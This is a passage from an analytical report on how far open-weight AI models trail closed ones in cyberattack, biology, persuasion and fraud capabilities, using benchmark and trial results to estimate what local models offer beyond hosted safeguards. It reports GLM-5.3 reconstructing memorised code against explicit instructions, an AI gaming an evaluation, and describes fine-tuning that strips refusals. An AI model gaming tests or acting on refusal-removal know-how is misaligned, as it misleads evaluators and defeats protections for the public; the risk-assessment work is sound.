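The newest release suggests a much shorter lag. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, so simply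 matching models by score puts the open-weight model about two months behind.

Moonshot's own test results are less even. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprints them in full. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to Opus 5.5 and well ahead of Astra. On Program Bench it scored 31.5%, against 50% for Astra and 65% for Opus 5.5. On a set of scientific command-line tasks it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for Astra. Moonshot has an incentive to present its model favourably, so the poor results are more convincing than the good ones.

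ITHome also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena after more than 17,500 sessions. Agent Arena ranks models using signals from real users' sessions with agents, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands, rather than votes. A rank does not convert into a lag in months, but 13th place is a much weaker result than second place on the Artificial Analysis index. Similarly, the earlier Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

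Two months is therefore probably too short for long agentic jobs, though independent tests on private tasks could show otherwise.

### From months to the length of a task

A lag in months says little about which jobs a local model can do. Time horizons can help, because they have grown at a fairly steady rate. If the horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

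2^(L/D)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The table applies both doubling times to a hypothetical eight-hour horizon for the best closed model.

| Lag (L) | Factor when D = 4 | Open-weight horizon | Factor when D = 7 | Open-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
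| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.0 hours | 1.5 | 5.4 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.4 hours | 2.0 | 4.0 hours |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 1.4 hours | 2.7 | 3.0 hours |

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A model ten months behind can complete three-hour tasks at the slower rate of progress, but only tasks of less than an hour and a half at the faster rate.

The lag hardly matters on short tasks. If the closed model has a horizon of eight hours and the open-weight model has one of two hours, both will usually complete a job that takes an expert ten minutes, so U is close to F. On an eight-hour job, F is one half and U is much lower. A local model can therefore supply nearly all of the capability that safeguards withhold when providers block a short task, but it may supply very little for a long one until the next few releases.

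The calculation assumes that open-weight and closed horizons grow at the same steady rate. It also assumes that a lag measured on general benchmarks applies to long tasks, which is doubtful. In late 2025 Epoch's average lag was about three months, but Kimi K2 Thinking was more than eight months behind on METR's scale. The lower rows of the table are probably the better guide for agentic work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier jobs. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different time horizons. The factors in the table might therefore apply to another field where growth is equally fast, but the horizons in hours would not.

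A weaker model can make up some of the difference by trying again. louismegatron argues that Chinese models can match the leading closed models on METR's tasks by running twice, and still cost less. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

METR's results suggest that attempts often are not independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third, so it could raise the success rate from roughly half to two-thirds at most. It also helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer system usually knows at once, but judging a piece of research may take an expert.

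## The lag on cyberattack tasks

Researchers have measured the lag more thoroughly for cyberattacks than for any other dangerous task. An attack either works or doesn't, so a program can score it, and testers can stage it safely on machines set up for the purpose. During 2026, two government institutes and several companies tested open-weight models this way. Most of their estimates put the lag between four and seven months. The shorter estimates were mainly for brief, self-contained tasks, and the longer ones for attacks with many steps.

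An attacker typically finds a flaw in software, builds an exploit (a program or input that uses the flaw to gain access or control), and then moves through a network. Open-weight models nearly match closed ones at finding flaws, but they are further behind at building exploits and furthest behind at carrying an attack through a whole network.

### Short tasks

In its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 tasks, each testing one kind of skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking weak encryption. The 18 easiest require a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

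At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The matches also held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens on each, so the short lag does not depend on the smaller token budget.

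CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, using different tests and combining the scores by item response theory. Against newer closed models, GLM-5.2 did much worse:

| Score (%) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CTF Archive consists of difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each of 16 levels of control, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

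CAISI tested the three closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off but their trained refusals in place. The scores therefore estimate F, the success rate without safeguards, and an ordinary customer might have much less success with the same models. CAISI ran separate refusal tests on what hosted services block.

Open-weight models do best at finding flaws in source code, at least in tests by security companies. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* compares models by F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 23.6%, but finding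 each real flaw cost $0.15 with GLM-5.3 and $1.04 with Opus 4.8.

This tie is weak evidence about the lag. The older Opus 4.7 scored 36.4% on the same measure, far above its successor, so the test is measuring something other than general progress in cyber skill. The tie does show that a cheap local model can be as useful for this work as some expensive hosted ones.

### A 32-step attack

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

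GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the leading model for cyberattacks even at its release. AISI saw roughly the same pattern on its other ranges, but considers this comparison weaker than the one on narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. That would be an advantage on the short tasks, but repeated runs don't help when a model stalls at the same point every time.

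In July the two institutes together tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

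These rates put U at about 0.1 and F at about 0.65, so U/F is roughly 0.15. Running Kimi K3 locally therefore adds capability on this attack only if hosted services let through fewer than about one attempt in seven. The ratio is rough because U is based on one success in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

The institutes found a larger gap in building exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. An attacker who needed that outcome would have gained nothing from Kimi K3, even if it was only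 a few months behind.

Irregular, a security company that also tests models for their developers, found a similar pattern on harder tasks. Its CyScenarioBench test suite consists of multi-stage attacks in which the model has to keep track of logins, machines and failed attempts. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the suite at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and that summer Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to do so. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but had not solved a scenario.

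Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a verified success on FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of open-ended research challenges on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. U is at or near zero on these challenges, so a local model adds little or nothing yet, even if hosted services block every request.

### Why long attacks separate the models

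Suppose a model completes each step of an attack with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. It then completes all 32 steps with probability p³². Raising p from 95% to 99% increases the share of attempts it finishes from 19% to 72%.

The same assumption gives the average number of steps a model completes:

p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

Setting this equal to each model's average on "The Last Ones" gives a rough reliability per step, which can be used to predict how often the model would complete every step.

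| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Predicted full completions | Reported full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92% | 8% | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 96% | 25% | 1 in 10 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 99% | 80% | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The implied rates are calculated from the averages, not measured by AISI. All the models finished less often than predicted, which suggests that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones, though with so few runs the shortfall could be chance. Even so, the table suggests that the models may be close on any one step. GLM-5.2 would need to improve by only about seven percentage points per step to go from never finishing to finishing most of the time.

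Compounding doesn't lengthen the lag by itself. If GLM-5.2 were as reliable on each step as a closed model four months older, the two would finish equally often, and the lag on the range would also be four months. But compounding magnifies differences in reliability that are easy to miss on short tasks. On a set of 70 tasks, a model that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time differ by about three tasks. A tester could easily treat that as a tie and conclude that the weaker model had caught up. If the models had those same success rates on each of 32 steps, they would complete all the steps about 19% and 72% of the time.

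Open-weight models may also trail by more on skills that matter mainly in long attacks. Irregular attributes most of the gap to reliability and efficiency over long runs, including the ability to recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished result. It attributes less of the gap to basic security knowledge. GLM-5.2's runs on "The Last Ones" look consistent with that. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before it stalled.

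AISI warns that a model may stall in this way either because it does not know how to do the next step or because it cannot plan and act coherently for that long. The curves look the same in both cases. The difference matters for delegation, because a stronger coordinating agent might make up for poor planning but not for a missing skill.

### Cyber skill measured in hours

Lyptus Research applied METR's time horizon measure to cyberattacks. Its study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, covers 291 tasks and models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take a person, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a report on a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about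 3.2 hours.

Lyptus found that the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, and that the time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. GLM-5 was therefore one doubling time behind, so its horizon would be about 1.6 hours, half that of the best closed model.

The horizon depends heavily on how many tokens a model may use. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. If open-weight models gain less from a larger budget, the lag at realistic budgets is longer than 5.7 months. GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's range and apparently benefited little from most of its budget. This suggests that open-weight models do gain less, but one model on a small number of ranges is too little evidence to establish it.

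### GLM-5.3

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, before AISI published the estimate, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had recorded. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. The first real opportunity to test this came with GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August 2026.

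Even Z.AI's own scores put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though level with the leading models at finding them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

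Z.AI also pointed to a public register of flaws awaiting repair. noze's *GLM-5.3* counted 2,436 entries in it on 18 August, of which the register had disclosed 53. Several organisations had contributed to the register, and one security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings. The total therefore measures the output of a joint programme and is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can find by itself.

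Outside testers' estimates of the lag vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index, dated 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how Epoch built a cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits.

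These estimates may disagree less than they seem to, because when the frontier moves in jumps, a small difference in score can change the lag by months. If both estimates count back from August, a lag of four months leads to April and a lag of six or seven months to January or February. The jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fall between those dates. A model that scored just above the level they reached would be four months behind, and one that scored slightly below it would be at least six months behind.

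Results on ExploitBench favour the shorter figure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic made 410 attempts each with GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, and that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of them and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.AI's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is also close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Scores from different testers are not strictly comparable, but Z.AI's 78.0% for Mythos 5 is near the institutes' 76.2% for the leading US models, so the tests were probably similar.

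However, Anthropic and Z.AI both have reasons to make GLM-5.3 look strong. Z.AI sells access to it, and Anthropic argues that publishing such weights is dangerous. CAISI's estimate is more credible than either company's because CAISI sells neither company's models.

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the closed models of the time. In July the leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. If the two tests counted success in the same way, U/F would be about a quarter. Open-weight models also improved abruptly. Kimi K3 had no successes in July, and roughly six weeks later GLM-5.3, which succeeded in about one attempt in eight, was available to download.

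Irregular's tests suggest a longer lag on sustained attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate evaluations, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The scenario sets differed, so these results can't be converted into a lag in months, but the differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

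### Turning published fixes into attacks

Epoch AI's other autumn result concerns a task that a real attacker would want done. When browser developers fix a security flaw, the fix often appears in their public code before the updated browser reaches users. Anyone who can work out what the fix is for has a short time to attack people who don't have it yet. In the past, working this out took expertise that few people had.

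Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the version number of a Firefox release and access to the code changes published after it. Without help, the model produced working exploits for all six releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news account, reports that each took between 12 and 48 hours. The exploits let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page set up for the attack. Epoch puts the cost at about $1,000 for each release.

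The six successes are not fully independent. Every exploit also needed an unpublished flaw, and the model found the same one afresh each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in the 27 October release of Firefox after Epoch reported it, so an attacker starting now would need a different one. Still, GLM-5.3 repeatedly found an unknown flaw in a major browser without help.

Epoch also tried Chrome, spending about $100,000 without success. U therefore depends on the task and target. For Firefox in that period, U was close to one, so someone refused by hosted services could have gained nearly the whole capability from a local model, while the same model apparently added nothing for Chrome.

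There is no good way to turn the Firefox result into a lag. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, but it scored each fix separately and required the exploit to run the attacker's code. Epoch required only one working exploit per release, let the model choose among the available fixes, and counted reading files as success. Without a closed model's result on Epoch's test, nobody can say how much earlier a closed model could have passed it.

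### Underrated or overrated

Some researchers think that tests like these underestimate open-weight models. AISI says its own tests probably do so slightly, because it made no special effort to tune its setup for each open-weight model. CAISI did not test any version with the trained refusals removed. This matters little for exploit building, where GLM-5.2 did not refuse, but refusals could lower scores on other tasks.

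dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* makes a stronger claim. Its testers ran open-weight models on ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a practice application. V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 approached the scenarios differently and succeeded on different ones. When the testers counted a success by either model, the pair matched Opus 4.7.

Such a pair has twice the token budget of a single model (10 or 50 million tokens instead of 5 or 25 million), and ten scenarios are a small sample. But an attacker can run two cheap models and usually knows when one of them has worked, so the comparison reflects how people could use them. U for a short attack should therefore be the success rate of the best combination of local models a person can run, which may be noticeably higher than any single model's score. Long attacks probably benefit less, because if both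 models stall before the end, neither finishes the attack.

Memory has the opposite effect. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, though sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even after Irregular explicitly told it not to.

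Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is in the training data. Closed models do it too, so its effect on the lag is uncertain, but it weakens any claim based on flaws in well-known software. CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 narrowly beat its closed competitors, uses known flaws. The Firefox test and Irregular's attack scenarios are less exposed, because they required the model to produce a working attack.

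The size of the lag may also depend on how open-weight developers train their models. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so the copied answers would contain little about advanced attacks. Graphistry likewise suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but neither claim is proven.

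GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can improve a model's cyber skill without distilling answers from a closed model, so better safeguards on hosted models would not necessarily lengthen the lag on cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.AI says the abilities appeared as it expanded the model's training in longer and more varied software projects. Cyber skill may therefore be partly a by-product of training a model to program better.

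All these measurements predate the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026. If its cyber skill has kept up with its overall score, the lag could now be shorter than any of them. But that isn't a safe assumption, because Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits than one would expect from its general scores.

### What a simulated network leaves out

Success on a range falls well short of a successful attack on a real company. "The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route from start to finish, which a real network may not have. The model starts inside the network, and getting in is often a large part of an attacker's work. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself if someone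 directs it to and gives it initial access.

Defences would lower every model's success rate, but probably more for models that need more attempts. On a range without defenders, a model that fails at a step can try again until its tokens run out, losing only time and money, but on a watched network every failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice. Suppose two models can both finish a 32-step attack when there are no defenders, but one needs one attempt per step and the other needs three. If each attempt carries a 2% risk of discovery, and discovery ends the attack, the first model gets through unnoticed 52% of the time and the second 14% of the time.

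The numbers are invented, but the direction is likely to hold. Open-weight models trail most in reliability, and mistakes can set off alarms. The lag may therefore be longer than the seven months AISI measured on its ranges when the target is well defended. The shorter figures for narrow tasks are a better guide when the target is unmonitored and has an old, unpatched flaw.

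## Biology, persuasion and misuse that older models can already do

The four-to-seven-month lag on cyberattack tests does not apply to other kinds of misuse. On written tests of biological knowledge, open-weight models were already close to a leading closed model in 2025. In political persuasion, a small, suitably tuned open-weight model matched a much larger closed one. Bulk fraud and harassment require so little skill that open-weight models have been capable of them for years.

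### Tests of expert knowledge in biology

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its general ability. They then trained it on biology questions and on searching the web.

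The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. After retraining removed its refusals, the model beat OpenAI's estimate of an expert's score. Someone who tested only the released model would have put U, the local model's success rate, at zero.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had released less than four months earlier. The two scored closest on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rarely write down. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained model one point ahead of o3. Zhang, citing the same study, puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card tested the released one, which may explain the disagreement. Margins of error on such tests can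 be several points wide, so a one-point difference doesn't show that either model is better.

On its other internal biology tests, OpenAI found the retrained model weaker than o3. The model card also compares the models with scientists who hold PhDs:

| Test | Expert score | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | All between the two |
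| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | All below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below |

The models therefore did well on obscure facts but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. The closed model o3 showed the same pattern. On the last two tests, it scored higher than gpt-oss but still below the expert level.

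Other open-weight models performed nearly as well. Moonshot's Kimi K2 roughly equalled the retrained gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, even though OpenAI had not retrained Kimi K2 or given it web access. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the retrained gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3. SecureBio still judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall.

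But o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model for biology. In July 2025 the company had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having reached its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that threshold even after retraining. The near-tie with o3 therefore shows that the lag was short, but not that it had disappeared.

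The same study suggests why the gap was smaller in biology than in cyberattacks. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the web better. Neither helped with cyberattacks, because gpt-oss never refused those tasks and web pages seldom contained anything useful. Instead, gpt-oss failed because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. Answering a biology question doesn't require a model to follow a plan for hours, so the biology test barely measures reliability on long tasks, where open-weight models trail most.

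Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to still work after a model is downloaded, but it had no visible effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving a dataset is mild filtering, though, and stricter filtering might work better.

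### Newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers closed models released up to October 2025. The best of them first outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions at the start of 2024, and later exceeded that baseline by up to 60%. The institute, citing outside data, puts the general lag between open and closed models at four to eight months. If the same lag held in biology, open-weight models reached the PhD baseline before the end of 2024, and nobody can now withdraw those models.

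It is less certain how well the newest open-weight models do in biology. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, had state-of-the-art scores for searching and browsing the web. Since browsing raised gpt-oss's biology scores, Kimi K2.5 probably does better than gpt-oss, but this is an inference from its browsing skill. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, they concentrated on cyberattacks. More broadly, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) points out that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results.

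Open-weight models are approaching a level that gives some reason for concern. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks four months later. If the lag in biology is similar, people can already download a model about as capable in biology as Opus 4.6. That would not mean the model is dangerous in practice, because Anthropic was describing the limits of its tests and had not shown that Opus 4.6 could give this help.

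### From test scores to laboratory work

Two models with equal test scores may differ in how much they help someone, and both may help very little. Experts usually write the test questions and use the right technical terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. But following a procedure is harder than writing one, and a later trial tested whether the advantage also holds in a laboratory.

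*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and gave the other half access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

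Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded on all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

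The trial is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The participants' experience helps explain how a model can beat experts on a test and still help less than expected in the lab. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the novices would have had trouble noticing. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

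About 60% of the people with AI also uploaded images for the models to analyse. A novice could have shown o3 a photograph of a failed experiment, but not gpt-oss, which reads only text. The two models score nearly the same on written tests of tacit knowledge, but the ability to read images might matter more in a laboratory than several points on such a test.

### What the trial says about later models

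The participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and gained access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer systems make fewer errors in biology and people are getting better at using them. Closed models have improved greatly since the trial, so its result is not an upper limit on how much those of late 2026 could help a novice.

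The trial is more useful as evidence about today's local models. It used closed models without safety classifiers, so it measured something closer to F, the success rate without safeguards, than to what an ordinary customer gets. GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial ended. If that is also true in biology, a novice with an uncensored copy of GLM-5.2 and enough hardware could now get at least as much help as the participants did. The best estimate of that help is modest, with a wide margin of error.

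A trained biologist might benefit much more, because they know the field well enough to discard wrong answers and use the right ones. The trial included no trained biologists, so it offers little reassurance about the state programmes that worried Anthropic.

### Persuasion

Model size matters less in persuasion than in most other areas. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

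Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in persuasion. Differences in later training could have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which presumably differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison, slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also helped, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

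For local models, the most relevant test used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, while a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o took an estimated 50 times as much computation to train. Among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, tenfold more computation added about 1.8 points, so a fiftyfold difference would be worth

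1.8 × log₁₀(50) ≈ 3.1 points

Choosing among replies was thus worth about as much as fifty times the computation.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says the result shows that very small models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The small model did match the 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version was more persuasive, at 11.8 points. The small model also relied on a second model, a tuned version of GPT-4o, to choose its replies. A user without access to a closed model would have to train an open-weight one for that job, which seems feasible, but the experiment did not test it.

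A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that newer models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. All the models were closed, so the study did not test whether open-weight ones would do as well.

Local models might come close, because the AI's advantage seems to come at least partly from writing long replies quickly. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. A local model can also write long replies quickly, though it may have fewer relevant facts to put in them.

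The closed models in both sets of experiments argued for political positions when the researchers told them to, so a local model may add little to ordinary political persuasion. It is more likely to help with deceptive campaigns that a provider would refuse to assist or shut down.

### Fraud, harassment and other old capabilities

Sending thousands of scam messages or flooding one person with abuse requires fluent writing in large quantities. Models could produce that by 2023, so people who misuse them in these ways don't need the best one.

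By May 2024, an open-weight model had effectively caught up with GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Since then, a downloadable model has been capable enough for any misuse that requires only GPT-4's general ability, and this would remain true even if the lag at the frontier doubled.

Criminals adopted such tools early. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of WormGPT and FraudGPT, two tools for deceiving people, as evidence that attackers alter open-weight models to remove refusals or cause harm. They also list uncensored versions of DeepSeek's R1 that anyone can download. A more serious example is the altered image generators that people use to make child sexual abuse material.

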